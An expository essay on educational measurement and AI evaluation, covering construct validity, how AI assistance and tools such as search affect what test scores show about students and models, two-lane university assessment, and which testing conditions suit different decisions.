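# Separating tool-assisted from unassisted ability when testing people and AI models

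## What a test score claims, and how outside help changes it

Educational measurement is the study of how to draw defensible conclusions about what people know or can do from their performance on a test. Its central concept is validity, which is how well evidence and reasoning support a particular interpretation and use of a score. The field developed when people took tests alone or with aids the examiner had chosen, such as a calculator or a formula sheet. Students now often have access to an AI system that can do the whole task, and people who test AI models often give them web search, code tools and other software. In both cases, someone has to work out how much of the result to attribute to the test taker, and much of the theory needed to do so predates the technology.

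Suppose a student gets 78 out of 100 on a history essay. She gave a chatbot the question, asked for a draft, rewrote two of its five paragraphs and left the other three unchanged. Suppose also that a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, answers 200 science questions while connected to a search engine and gets 156 right, which is also 78%. The teacher concludes that the student can argue from historical evidence, and the evaluator concludes that the model knows a lot of science. Both may be right, but the scores alone can't show it, because part of the student's score came from the chatbot's work and part of the model's came from the search engine and whoever wrote the pages it returned.

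Van Haastrecht, de Groot and colleagues (2025), of the Dutch testing institute Cito, point out in *Artificial intelligence for educational measurement* that generative AI has made it trivial to produce written work without the writing ability or grasp of the subject that such work used to require. They don't expect detection software to solve the problem, since it flags honest work by mistake and students can edit their text to avoid detection. In *Generative AI as a Design Variable*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to what assessment designers call an evidence rule, the procedure that turns a piece of work into a fact about the student. For example, a rule might give a score of 1 for a correct answer to a physics problem. That rule worked because getting the answer took some knowledge of physics. Once an AI system may have produced the answer, the score could reflect the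 student's competence or the system's capability.

### The construct and the interpretation

The teacher cares about a construct, which is the ability or trait that a tester wants to measure, as distinct from the score. The standard account is *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) by Cronbach and Meehl, two psychologists on the American Psychological Association committee that had introduced the term "construct validity". The paper defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance." Nobody observes a construct directly. Its content comes from predictions of the form "a person with this attribute will, in situation X, probably act in manner Y". For example, a student who can argue from historical evidence should be able to do so in an exam hall, and about a war she hasn't written on before. So a claim about a construct is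 also a claim about how someone will probably act in situations other than the test.

For that reason Cronbach and Meehl thought it naive to ask whether a test is valid. Researchers validate an inference from the score, and one test can support some inferences and not others. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, built this into a general theory in a 1989 handbook chapter. He restated it in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), where he wrote that validity is a property of the meaning of the scores, and that scores depend on the questions, the people responding and the context of the assessment. A chatbot is part of that context, so the essay that scored 78 is poor evidence that the student can write such an essay on her own, but fairly good evidence that she can produce one with a chatbot's help.

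Although the phrase "attribute of people" mentions only people, Messick also allowed scores to describe groups, environments and objects. A score can therefore describe an AI model, or a student working with one, provided that whoever reports it has decided which of the two it describes.

A log of how a student wrote a text can help a teacher assess writing ability with or without AI. SchrijfBlik, a Cito prototype described by van Haastrecht and colleagues, is a writing environment with a built-in chatbot. It logs what the student asks the chatbot and what she pastes, and gives the teacher a timeline of how the text grew. Such logs are response-process evidence, meaning records of how someone reached an answer. A teacher can use the log to separate the student's sentences from the chatbot's when assessing independent writing, or treat it as direct evidence of how well the student writes with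 AI. In practice, teachers valued the tool mainly for feedback during a course, because graded writing tests usually take place in classrooms that restrict AI.

### Scores that carry too much, and tests that cover too little

Messick named two threats to validity and thought both were present in every assessment. Construct-irrelevant variance is differences in scores that come from something other than what the test is meant to measure (the construct). Construct underrepresentation means that the test leaves out important parts of the construct.

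Irrelevant influences can lower or raise a score. A science test written in dense prose gives poor readers scores that understate their knowledge of science. An aid that removes this kind of barrier without changing the construct is called an accommodation, while one that changes the construct is called a modification. Messick called influences that raise scores "construct-irrelevant easiness". His examples were a reading passage that some test takers already know well and a sight-reading exercise that a musician happens to have practised. The undeclared chatbot is another example, and so is contamination, where a model was trained on the test questions and can answer some of them from memory.

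Taking aids away creates the opposite risk, underrepresentation. If the construct is "can do the work of a structural engineer", a test without design software leaves out much of the work. In Messick's example, an employer only wants to predict performance in a job that demands both reading and subject knowledge. The reading load in a subject test helps that prediction, but it becomes contamination when someone interprets the score as subject knowledge. Likewise, help from AI can be contamination for one claim and part of the construct for another. Messick warned that deciding which is which is "a tricky and contentious issue".

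### Checking a score against other measures

To find out which construct a score reflects, a teacher can check what else it correlates with. Agreement with other measures of the same construct is called convergent evidence, and lack of agreement with measures of different constructs is called discriminant evidence. Cronbach and Meehl made up an example of a test that might measure either proneness to anxiety or academic aspiration. Its scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. These results fit anxiety better, since a measure of aspiration should have correlated with social class and vocational aim.

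Suppose, with invented figures, that marks for take-home history essays correlate 0.70 with marks for take-home physics problems but only 0.25 with marks for history essays written in an exam hall. The marks then agree more between two subjects done at home than between two measures of the same subject. The same chatbots may have helped with both sets of homework, but diligence could also explain the pattern, because it would affect homework more than a timed exam. The pattern is a reason to investigate further but doesn't yet establish that AI was involved.

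Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough limits on the contamination. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. If a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition excludes knowledge, then at least 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does call for creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is 36%, which puts that share between 36% and 84%. The same calculation applies to outside help. If essay marks correlated 0.50 with the capability of the chatbot each student used, at least 25% of the variance would have nothing to do with writing ability. But this holds only if the choice of chatbot is unrelated to writing ability. If better writers also pay for better chatbots, the irrelevant share could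 be below 25%.

Correlations also can't reveal when help raises every score by the same amount. Suppose a chatbot adds 15 points to every essay in a class. The ranking, the variance and the correlations with other measures all stay the same, but if the pass mark is 60, everyone who would have scored 45 alone now passes. This doesn't matter to a teacher who only needs to know who is best, but it badly misleads a licensing body that needs to know who is good enough, or an evaluator who compares a model's search-assisted score with a fixed threshold.

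### From performance to decision

Messick's theory covers nearly everything that could bear on a score, which made it hard to apply to a particular test. Michael Kane, a later measurement theorist, recast validation as an argument in steps, each of which needs its own support. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, describes four inferences. Scoring goes from a performance to a score, generalisation from that score to the one the test taker could expect over similar tasks, extrapolation from there to performance in the wider domain outside the test, and implications from there to a decision. An undeclared aid harms each inference in a different way.

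The marker applies the marking scheme correctly and the essay deserves its 78, but it is wrong to assume that the work is the student's own. The count of 156 correct answers for the model with search is also accurate, but if one of the pages it found contained the answer key, the model copied some of those answers.

Generalisation can fail unnoticed because the usual check is consistency. If the student writes five essays with the same chatbot and scores between 76 and 80 each time, the marks look very reliable, but they may be reliable measures of the chatbot. If she loses access, or the company replaces the system, her expected score changes even though she hasn't. The science score has the same weakness, since a search engine's results vary from month to month.

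How well a test score predicts performance elsewhere depends on whether the same help will be available. For a student who will always have a chatbot at work, the assisted score may be a better guide than the unassisted one. A hospital that runs a model on a closed network, without search, needs the model's score without search. Readers who don't know that a score was assisted can't judge whether it applies to their situation.

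The last inference is the decision, where errors start to do harm. The school moves the student into an advanced course and cancels the writing support she needed. Errors can also arise when nobody reports that an aid was missing. For example, a safety reviewer sees a low score and concludes that a model can't do something dangerous, unaware that the tester had switched off the tools that users will have.

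Disclosing the aid makes the inference from the score sound only if the claim also changes to include the aid. A score of 78 can begin to support the claim that the test-taker can write a history essay with this chatbot in this much time.

### Effects with a technology and effects of it

The comparison so far has been between tests taken with an aid and tests taken without one. A second comparison is needed because people also learn from their tools, or fail to learn because of them. Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, in *Partners in Cognition* (1991), distinguished effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is using it, from effects *of* a technology, which remain when the person works without it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the distinction with a pianist using a metronome. Playing more rhythmically while it ticks is an effect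 *with* the metronome, and having a better sense of rhythm afterwards is an effect *of* it.

An invented example shows why a tester needs more than two scores. A student writes an essay alone in September and gets 60. The same week she writes a comparable essay with a chatbot and gets 80, so the "effect with" the chatbot is 20 points. She uses the chatbot all year, and in June she writes alone again and gets 66. A year of school would have taught her something anyway, so her 6-point gain has to be compared with the gain of similar classmates who never used the chatbot. If they went from 60 to 67, the "effect of" using it was −1 point. A large "effect with" can therefore occur alongside a zero or negative "effect of", and the assisted score can't be used to tell these cases apart.

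Salomon and colleagues argued that both effects depend on the person's mindful engagement. In the essay case, copying three paragraphs and arguing with three paragraphs would therefore be different treatments, even with the same tool. Cronbach and Meehl had described a related distinction for coaching, which they credited to Gulliksen, an earlier writer on validity. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and the pupil also does better in school, the score should have risen. If only the test score rises, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning.

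### What sits the test when a model does

When a person takes a test, anything outside their body roughly counts as an aid. An AI system can be divided into test taker and aid in several ways, so it helps to know its parts.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training has set and that determine how the model responds to a given text. Before it answers, a model may produce reasoning, which is intermediate text in which it works through the problem, and testers can often adjust how much of this it does. Tools are other programs the model can use, such as a search engine, a calculator or an environment that runs code. Because the model only outputs text, it needs a scaffold, the software around it that recognises a tool request, such as a search, carries it out and returns the results. The scaffold also manages prompts, memory and repeated steps.

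In the invented science test, the scaffold sends the model a question and some instructions. The model reasons, then requests a search. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the model's working text, and the model either searches again or gives its final answer. The budget limits how long this can continue by capping tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), money, time and attempts. Elicitation is the tester's work to get the model to show what it can do, for instance by rewording instructions that the model misreads or fixing a scaffold that cuts answers off. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the higher score that better elicitation would have produced.

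Suppose the same model weights score 52% with brief reasoning and no search, 61% with longer reasoning and no search, and 78% with longer reasoning and search. All three scores could be published under the same model name. Whether longer reasoning counts as help or as part of the model's unassisted ability depends on how those terms are defined, so further testing can't settle it.

### Construct validity reaches AI evaluation

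AI researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and for years they mostly reported benchmark scores as if they were abilities. Position papers urging them to borrow from the social sciences had appeared by 2021, and more followed in 2024 and 2025. Kearns (2025), in an Oxford master's thesis titled *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, went further and fitted statistical models. Single benchmarks suffer from contamination and mistakes in the answer keys, but a pattern across many of them might reveal the underlying abilities.

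Psychologists do this for people with latent factor models. In the simplest version, with one ability, test taker *i*'s score on test *j* is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j \theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the unobserved ability, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly test *j* depends on it, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is measurement error. Researchers had already applied such models to AI benchmarks and found a dominant factor. Kearns argues that much of this factor is a stand-in for size, the number of weights in the model, because bigger models do better on nearly everything. A rival approach from computer science predicts scores from scaling laws, which relate performance to size, but it ignores measurement error and fits too closely to the benchmarks at hand. Kearns combined the two: size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with error. On results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard,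 a public table of model scores, the combined version removed the dominant size factor, fitted better for its complexity than the plain factor model, and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

The prediction result is more persuasive because it is the sort of convergent evidence that Cronbach and Meehl had in mind, but it doesn't prove that the extracted factors are abilities in any deeper sense. Kearns's model also includes size but not tools, scaffold or budget. If some models in a table had search and others didn't, a factor analysis could extract "had search" as a factor and a careless reader could label it "knowledge", just as size was mistaken for ability. In 2026, Gao and colleagues considered classroom assessment and treated AI as something the designer sets deliberately, together with the claim and the evidence for it.

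### Where models are unlike people

Human populations have no scaling laws, as Kearns notes, so a factor model for people can leave out size. Another difference is that AI models are easier to test repeatedly. A person who takes the same test twice remembers it and gets tired, but a model with fixed weights can take it a thousand times and start fresh each time, unless the scaffold stores something between runs. An evaluator can therefore directly measure a model's expected score over repeated testing, which psychologists have to estimate indirectly for people.

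Repeated testing requires a decision about how many tries to allow, though. If a model solves a certain problem on 30% of its tries, then with five independent tries and a reliable way of recognising a correct solution, it succeeds with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or about 83%. Both figures are correct, so the reader needs to know how many tries the model was allowed. Copying causes a different problem, because forty entries on a leaderboard may all derive from one published set of weights, and they would then not be the forty independent test takers that a factor analysis assumes.

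Models' test results also generalise less reliably than people's. If a twelve-year-old solves a word problem about Anna's apples, her teacher assumes she could solve the same problem about Omar's. Kearns cites several studies, up to 2025, in which paraphrasing questions or changing the names in arithmetic problems drastically shifted models' scores. An evaluator therefore has to test such assumptions for each model.

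The distinction between the effects with a technology and the effects of it also mostly disappears for AI models. Answering with search today doesn't make a model better without search tomorrow, because using the tool doesn't change its weights. Only further training does, and that arguably produces a new test taker.

A person can be tested in an obvious unaided condition, with a pencil and no devices. Disputes about whether to allow glasses or a dictionary are about departures from that condition. Models have no such condition, because to get any answer a tester must choose a prompt, a length of reasoning and a limit on tokens. Two careful testers can therefore publish different "unaided" scores for the same weights, with no standard condition to settle which score is right.

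## Choosing which ability the score should show

Before writing any rules about AI, a tester has to decide what the score must show. For a person, the main options are what she can do alone and what she can do with an AI system. Assessment specialists disagree about which matters more, though much of the disagreement disappears once they say what decision the score will inform.

### The case for testing people without AI

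People who use AI at work are usually still responsible for the result, so they have to notice when it is wrong. *When the Target Domain Changes* (Gui, 2026) discusses English tests for university admission. A student with every tool available still needs enough English to judge whether a translation is plausible or whether a suggested revision changes her meaning. The same holds in nursing, where the stakes are higher. *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)* (Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe, 2026) describes the risk that a student hands in a polished AI-written care plan and misses a contraindication, a reason why a treatment would harm this patient.

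AI can also be unavailable or too slow when someone needs it. In another of their examples, a student teacher submits an excellent unit plan but can't adapt in class when the pupils don't grasp a key concept. Skills also build on one another, so a pupil who can't read without help will struggle to learn history from a textbook. Some trials have found that AI help can weaken later unaided work.

These are good reasons, but the first, the need to check AI output, supports unassisted testing only indirectly. Someone who can write a care plan from scratch may still approve a bad one, because finding a flaw in fluent text is a different task from writing the text. Giving candidates faulty AI output and counting the faults they find would test checking directly. An unassisted test is a proxy for that, and how good a proxy it is probably varies by subject.

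### The case for testing the person with the tool

An unassisted score measures performance under conditions that many workers will rarely face. Stanford Accelerator for Learning's *Measuring what matters* (2026), which summarises a white paper written with the testing organisation ETS, recommends that assessment at work focus on the skills people will need as their workplaces change. Where those skills include working with AI, an unassisted test leaves out part of the ability it is meant to measure.

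Some philosophers doubt that the unaided person is the right unit to test. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on addresses he has written in a notebook, and Inga, who remembers them. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, and so counts as part of his mind. On this view, an examiner who took the notebook away would be testing only part of Otto. Theories of distributed cognition similarly hold that thinking can be spread across people and their instruments, and *Distributed learning* applies both ideas to how teachers should educate and assess people together with their tools. In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold extend the argument to AI tools, which they think could give people entirely new capabilities.

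The argument is most persuasive for assistive technology. Pritchard, English and Ravenscroft, in *Extended cognition, assistive technology and education*, hold that a device becomes part of a student's cognition when she uses it as fluidly and spontaneously as her biological abilities, not merely as an instrument. Morgan (2026), in *AI-proofing assessment could leave disabled students behind*, argues that for many disabled students, the AI tools that universities now treat as a threat are part of how they learn.

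Before chatbots were common, Fawns and O'Shea (2018) accepted in *Distributed Learning and Isolated Testing* that relying less on outside resources may make some knowledge more stable. But they thought it may also give students less practice working in complex social and technological settings. They therefore called for assessments that encourage students to use networks and technologies well and also test their understanding.

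However, the extended mind thesis doesn't settle what an examiner should measure. Otto always has his notebook and trusts what it contains without checking. A careful chatbot user does check, so by Clark and Chalmers's conditions the chatbot is less a part of her mind than of a careless user's, yet employers want the careful user. And unlike Otto with his notebook, someone who earns a certificate using an AI system may not have that system in their next job.

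Which score matters more for a job depends on how often the tool fails and how much harm errors do when it fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinic is choosing between two applicants and its AI assistant will be available for 98% of cases. With the assistant, the first applicant makes errors in 5% of cases and the second in 10%. Without it, the first makes errors in 60% of cases and the second in 20%. The first applicant's overall error rate is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 60%, or 6.1%, against 10.2% for the second. But if an error during an outage does more than about six times the harm of an error made with the assistant, the second applicant is the safer choice. The clinic needs both scores to make this comparison.

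### Two lanes

The University of Sydney wants evidence of both assisted and unassisted ability and collects it in separate tasks. Its *Teaching and Learning Response to Artificial Intelligence* describes a "two-lane" approach. Lane 1 consists of supervised, in-person assessments that verify what each student has achieved, such as written exams, oral exams and clinical tests. Lane 2 consists of unsupervised work, such as essays, data analyses and portfolios, intended mainly to help students learn. Teachers can't prohibit AI in lane 2, and students have to acknowledge using it. The classification took effect in the second semester of 2025, and the university expected whole degree programmes to take two or three years to adopt it fully.

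In lane 1, the examiner controls the conditions. Many lane 1 tasks will exclude AI, but some can allow it. The University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment* gives the example of architecture, where firms already use image generators to develop ideas. A supervised mock client meeting could include one. The university also checks learning mainly across a degree, so a course can consist entirely of open tasks if a later supervised task tests what the course taught.

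Adding the two kinds of mark together can hide a failure in the supervised part. Suppose a student gets 45 in a supervised exam and 90 for an open essay, each worth half the course. If the pass mark is 50, she passes with an average of 67.5, although she failed the only part that showed what she could do without unrestricted AI. Some disciplines at Sydney are considering "hurdle" tasks in lane 1, which a student must pass whatever her other marks, with lane 2 work graded pass or fail. That would solve the problem. The same guidance also suggests giving lane 2 more weight because students put more effort into it, which would make the problem worse if there were no hurdle.

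The University of Sydney rejects the compromise of a traffic-light scale, which might allow AI for brainstorming but forbid it for drafting. Nobody can enforce such limits in unsupervised work or reliably detect breaches, and the university holds that any unenforceable restriction damages validity. A mark of 70 would then mean different things for a student who kept to the limit and one who didn't, and the marker couldn't tell which student was which.

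*The two-lane road to hell is paved with good intentions* (2025) replies that the same argument would justify setting assignments in which students may hire ghostwriters, since universities can't always detect them either. It calls that absurd and concludes that a middle lane, with limited use of AI, is essential. The comparison shows that a practice can deserve a ban even when it is hard to detect. It is weaker against the narrower claim that a university shouldn't certify a skill based on work whose authorship it can't check. Ghostwriters also cost money, while AI drafts are nearly free, so AI is likely to put many more marks in doubt.

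A limit on tool use can still help students who follow it by steering them towards the practice they need, so allowing limited use is reasonable in low-stakes coursework. New South Wales has reduced the stakes of take-home work. According to the NSW Department of Education's *New rules for schools on AI in take-home HSC assessments* (2026), schools may set only one take-home task for the Higher School Certificate, the state's school-leaving qualification, and it can count for at most 15% of the school-based component.

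### Validity and cheating

Sydney's objection to unenforceable rules fits a more general argument in *Validity matters more than cheating* (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that cheating is harmful mainly because it leaves a university unable to certify what a student can do. Other problems have the same effect, such as an exam format that prevents a disabled student from showing what she knows. If both are validity problems, a university can weigh one against the other. For example, remote supervision software may deter some cheating but exclude some students. AI detectors may identify some probable breaches but give markers false confidence that everyone else complied.

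On this view, using AI becomes unacceptable when it threatens validity. If a chatbot wrote the analysis in an essay meant to show analytical skill, the student gets no credit for the analysis, because the marker has no evidence that she can do it. Dawson and colleagues regard withholding credit as assessment, not punishment, and it leaves room for a resit. They also put more of the responsibility on institutions, which shouldn't set rules that students will probably break.

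Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on a standards-based system, in which each student has to reach fixed outcomes and one student's mark doesn't affect another's. In a competition for 50 scholarships, a student who uses an undeclared aid takes a place from someone else, so fairness needs a separate argument. Deterrence is also a problem, because if the usual penalty is a resit, a student short of time may decide to risk being caught. Dawson and colleagues allow for stronger consequences, including exclusion, when a pattern of behaviour means the university can no longer verify a student's learning.

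### Construct drift

Even when nobody cheats, a test can support the wrong claim if the ability people need has changed since the test was designed. Gui calls this AI-mediated construct drift. Universities use tests such as TOEFL and IELTS to judge whether applicants can study in English, and these tests are largely based on the assumption that students read, write and speak without help. If students now read with AI summaries, translate with AI and revise with AI feedback, the demands of study have changed but the tasks, marking criteria and interpretation of scores have not. A test that may have been sound when it was new then has construct underrepresentation, meaning that it leaves out part of the ability it is supposed to measure.

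The usual statistical checks can miss this. Markers may still agree with one another, scores may stay reliable, and the test may still correlate with other English tests, because those tests rest on the same assumption. To find drift, researchers have to look outside the test, for example at what students actually do in their courses and what the rules there permit. (Psychometricians also speak of "drift" when the statistical properties of test questions change over time, which is a separate matter.)

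Gui's first remedy, relabeling the score, takes little effort. An admissions officer who sees only "Writing: 25/30" can't tell whether the applicant can cope where academic writing involves AI. Labeling the score "unaided academic English proficiency" would narrow the claim to one the evidence can support.

Gui presents the drift in English tests as a hypothesis and offers no new data, so its extent is unknown. Even before AI, English scores only partly predicted academic results, and how well they did so varied by discipline and level of study. A weak correlation today therefore wouldn't establish drift. A better study would have the same students complete parallel tasks with and without AI, then compare how well each set of scores predicts their performance on assignments with known AI rules.

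Adding AI to the test could also be unfair, because native speakers usually don't take these tests. If an English test covered prompting and source checking, international applicants would have to prove skills that native speakers entering the same course don't have to prove. Gui therefore separates English without AI, English with AI, and general readiness to use AI in academic work. The last applies to every student, so it shouldn't be part of an English test without a specific justification.

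### The same limited assistant for everyone

Gui proposes testing English with what the paper calls bounded AI mediation. Every candidate gets the same assistant, with the same model version, instructions, permissions and time limit. The designers decide beforehand what the assistant may do, and the test platform records each exchange. This allows limited AI use in a controlled setting, where the software can enforce limits that a teacher can't enforce on homework.

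In Gui's sample task, a candidate reads two academic texts and writes a short argument that draws on both. The AI assistant can explain vocabulary, summarise single paragraphs and point out where the draft is incoherent, but it can't write a thesis statement, a full paragraph of argument or a conclusion. One of the texts comes with an AI-generated summary containing two factual errors, which the candidate has to find and correct from the original, so the task directly tests checking, which an unassisted essay doesn't. Markers could score the argument and the error detection separately, and use the record of exchanges with the assistant as evidence of how the candidate worked.

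Unrestricted access would look more like ordinary study, but candidates would bring different models and subscriptions, so their scores would be hard to compare. A ban gives comparable scores for unaided English but no information about English with AI. The bounded version should give comparable scores for assisted work, though only for work with that assistant. If the testing company keeps the same model for years, the scores stay comparable but students' tools change, which would be construct drift again. If it updates the model, it has to show that old and new scores mean the same thing. Equal access also doesn't guarantee equal benefit, because some candidates will have had more practice with similar systems. The designers would also have to check that a persistent candidate can't get the assistant to exceed its limits. Nobody has yet validated such a test, and Gui doesn't recommend that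 existing exams adopt it now.

### Frameworks for making the choice

Recent validity frameworks try to turn these arguments into a procedure. Gao and colleagues first ask whether skill with AI is part of the construct. If it is, the designer should require AI and collect evidence of how students use it, such as their prompts and revisions. If it isn't, the designer considers whether AI use would make the evidence of students' ability less trustworthy. If that risk is small, students can use AI for peripheral help. If it is large, the designer looks for a version of the task in which AI has a limited role or in which the student's exchange with it reveals her reasoning, such as defending a claim against AI-generated counterevidence. If no such version exists, the designer restricts AI. Gao and colleagues tried two tasks in an introductory physics course, but both required AI, so they illustrate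 only one branch of the procedure.

VAAI, by Woodworth and colleagues, is broader. It has eight dimensions, including the claim, the evidence, the limits on assistance, scoring and fairness, and a designer can specify each one at any of five levels of detail. The level depends on the consequences of the result. Feedback on a draft needs little more than a stated claim, but a professional licence needs a documented argument and continuous monitoring.

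Its most useful additions are probably two checks a teacher can make before any student takes the test. In an adversarial stress test, the teacher tries to complete the assignment with AI. If lightly revised output would earn a B+, the assignment doesn't require the ability it's meant to measure. A stop rule states in advance when nobody may interpret the result as planned without further evidence. For the nursing care plan, the rule applies if the student can't explain why her top two priorities shift when the patient's condition changes. A good plan then no longer counts as evidence of clinical judgement, whether or not anyone can prove that AI wrote it.

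*When Students Use AI* offers a checklist, V-CAD, that sorts ten threats to validity under six inferences, from defining the domain to using the score. For each threat, it lists a possible design change and evidence a teacher could collect locally. This is more specific than a general instruction to "consider validity", and it should help a teacher find which part of an argument has failed.

There is little evidence that any of this improves assessment. Woodworth and colleagues derived their dimensions from theory and say that nobody has validated the framework. It is unclear whether teachers can distinguish eight dimensions, or how well stress tests find important flaws. Students can also use AI to fabricate the revision histories and planning notes that teachers collect as evidence. Live questioning is harder to fake but takes a lot of time in a course with 600 students. One study that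 Woodworth and colleagues propose would have teachers redesign the same task twice, once with Kane's general approach and once with VAAI, and compare the results. That would fairly test whether the extra structure is worth the effort.

*The wicked problem of AI and assessment*, by Corbin, Bearman and colleagues, draws on interviews with 20 teachers who design assessments at a large university. It argues that the problem of AI in assessment may not have a correct solution. The frameworks are compatible with that view if teachers use them to expose a mismatch between claim and evidence, but someone still has to choose the claim.

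### Three targets for a model

An evaluator of AI models also has to choose what the score should show, and there are three main options. The first is how the model performs under a minimal setup, with the same short prompt, tools (if any) and budget for every model. The second is how the system performs as deployed, with the scaffold, tools, filters and limits that its users will have. The third is the best performance that testers can get from the model through careful elicitation.

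A research group tracking whether models improve from year to year needs to test them all with the same setup. Otherwise an apparent improvement could come from a better scaffold or a larger budget. But the common setup is a convention, and it can favour models whose training happens to suit it. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, is partly about whether to count scores from a standard setup or from one adapted to the model.

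A hospital buying a system to summarise patient records should test the system as it will be deployed, on records like its own and with the delays and spending limits that staff will face. If doctors will check every summary, the hospital also has to test doctors working with the system, because a product with a slightly higher error rate could be safer if its errors are easier to spot.

A danger threshold is a level of ability, for instance in designing a cyberattack, at which a developer or government requires stronger safeguards. To test whether a model has reached it, the score should show the best performance testers can obtain. A deployed product may refuse to help with an attack and so score close to zero, but the refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the ability, and someone may find a way round it. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task under the test conditions,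 while a failure shows only that these testers didn't get it to with the time and money they had. Because no test can establish the true maximum, evaluators have to report how hard they tried and leave a margin for ability they may have missed.

The same models can rank differently under the three targets. In an invented example, model A scores 60% under a common setup and model B scores 55%. When tested as products, A scores 70% and B scores 78%, because B's developer built a better scaffold. After a month of expert elicitation, A reaches 85% and B reaches 80%. The research group would rank A first, a buyer with similar tasks should prefer B, and a regulator with a threshold of 82% would have to act on A.

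The table applies this reasoning to eight decisions. The conditions it lists are defaults, and a tester who knows more about the setting may have good reason to choose others.

| Decision | Condition the score requires | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Granting a medical licence | Core clinical judgement without AI, plus a separate task with AI where practice relies on it | Doctors have to catch AI errors and act without AI, and a combined mark could hide a failure in either |
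| Moving a pupil on from basic reading | Without AI | Later subjects depend on the pupil's own reading |
| Hiring for a job in which AI is always available | With the employer's AI tools, including some faulty output | This is closest to the work, and the faulty output shows whether the applicant checks it |
| Admitting a student to a course taught in English | Without AI, and reported as such; bounded AI as a supplement once researchers have validated it | The student needs English of her own, but the unaided score doesn't show how she works with AI |
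| Awarding a degree | Supervised, with or without AI according to the stated outcomes | The university has to know under what conditions the student did the work |
| Buying a model for a hospital | System as deployed, with staff checking its output if they will do so in practice | Patients are affected by the whole arrangement, including the checks |
| Tracking progress from one model to the next | Common minimal setup | Changes in scaffold or budget would otherwise look like changes in the model |
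| Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold | The most that testers can obtain, with a safety margin | A determined user may get past refusals and build better tools than the product has |

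## Deciding which aids to allow

Some aids are compatible with what a tester wants a score to show, and others undermine it. Test designers have faced this choice for decades when arranging exams for students with disabilities and students still learning the language of the test. Their main reference is the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American bodies publish together: the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), the American Psychological Association and the American Educational Research Association (AERA). The newest edition in their *Open Access files* dates from 2014. A committee named in AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) is revising it, and AERA and NCME were still asking their members for comments in 2026. *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, by Zahner, Steedle and colleagues,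 reports that some respondents want the next edition to cover AI.

### The same aid in two tests

*Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (Rodriguez and Thurlow, 2025) quotes the current rule that an accommodation must "not alter the assessed construct" and should keep scores comparable enough to pool with everyone else's. Scores from a modified test need a different interpretation.

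Lovett (2023), in *Testing Accommodations for Students with Disabilities*, separates target skills, which the tester wants to measure, from access skills, which a person needs to take the test. In a psychometrics exam, calculating a standard error is a target skill, while seeing the questions, concentrating until the end and filling in small circles with a pencil are access skills. An accommodation should make up for weak access skills without helping with target skills.

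Whether an aid is an accommodation depends on the skill being tested. In a mathematics test, software that reads the questions aloud gives a pupil with dyslexia access to the problem, but she still has to solve it. In a reading test, turning print into words is often part of the target skill, and the software does that for her. *Rethinking "Standardization" for NAEP to Increase Equity and Access* (Tindal, 2025) explains that this is why NAEP, the US government's national survey of pupils' attainment, allows reading aloud in mathematics but not in reading. The measurement researcher Stephen Sireci advised NAGB, NAEP's governing board, that scores from reading tests taken with oral help shouldn't be combined with standard scores. A designer who wanted to measure only comprehension could treat the same software as an accommodation, but calling the construct "reading" would then be misleading.

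Whether to allow calculators also depends on what the test measures. An algebra test usually measures whether a pupil can set up and solve an equation, and a calculator prevents arithmetic slips that would hide that ability. In an arithmetic test, a calculator produces the answer. Smarter Balanced, a group of US states that share tests, allows calculators on questions about concepts and procedures but not on questions about computation. Tindal suggests giving them to everyone on concept and procedure questions, because their average effect on scores there is small. But an earlier review by Tindal and a colleague found that calculators may help with some problems and not others, so a designer should check the effect on each question as well as the average.

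Testers often don't know whether a change to a test has kept scores comparable, so Lovett uses "accommodation" for all such changes, whether or not they do. Official lists also differ on which aids count as accommodations. Smarter Balanced treats word prediction, which suggests the next word as a student types, as an accommodation for students who need it, while some states offer it to every student.

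### Who gains from the aid

Judgements about constructs can be wrong, so researchers also look at who benefits from an aid. The interaction hypothesis holds that a proper accommodation raises the scores of people who face the barrier and doesn't raise anyone else's. A weaker standard asks only for a differential boost, meaning that people with the barrier gain more than the others do:

$$B = (A_b - U_b) - (A_o - U_o)$$

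Here $A$ is a group's average score with the aid and $U$ its average without. The subscript $b$ stands for the group with the barrier and $o$ for the others. The interaction hypothesis requires the second bracket to be about zero, while a differential boost requires only that $B$ is positive. (Names vary: Rodriguez and Thurlow call the strict version the "differential-boost hypothesis" and the weaker one the "interaction hypothesis".)

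To estimate $B$, a researcher needs both groups to take equivalent tests with and without the aid, preferably in random order. Comparing students who happened to receive the aid with students who didn't can be badly misleading. Tindal describes a study by Ricci of fourth-graders with disabilities in three states. Students who had reading questions read aloud to them scored 0.46 to 1.02 standard deviations lower than those who didn't, most likely because schools had given the aid to weaker readers.

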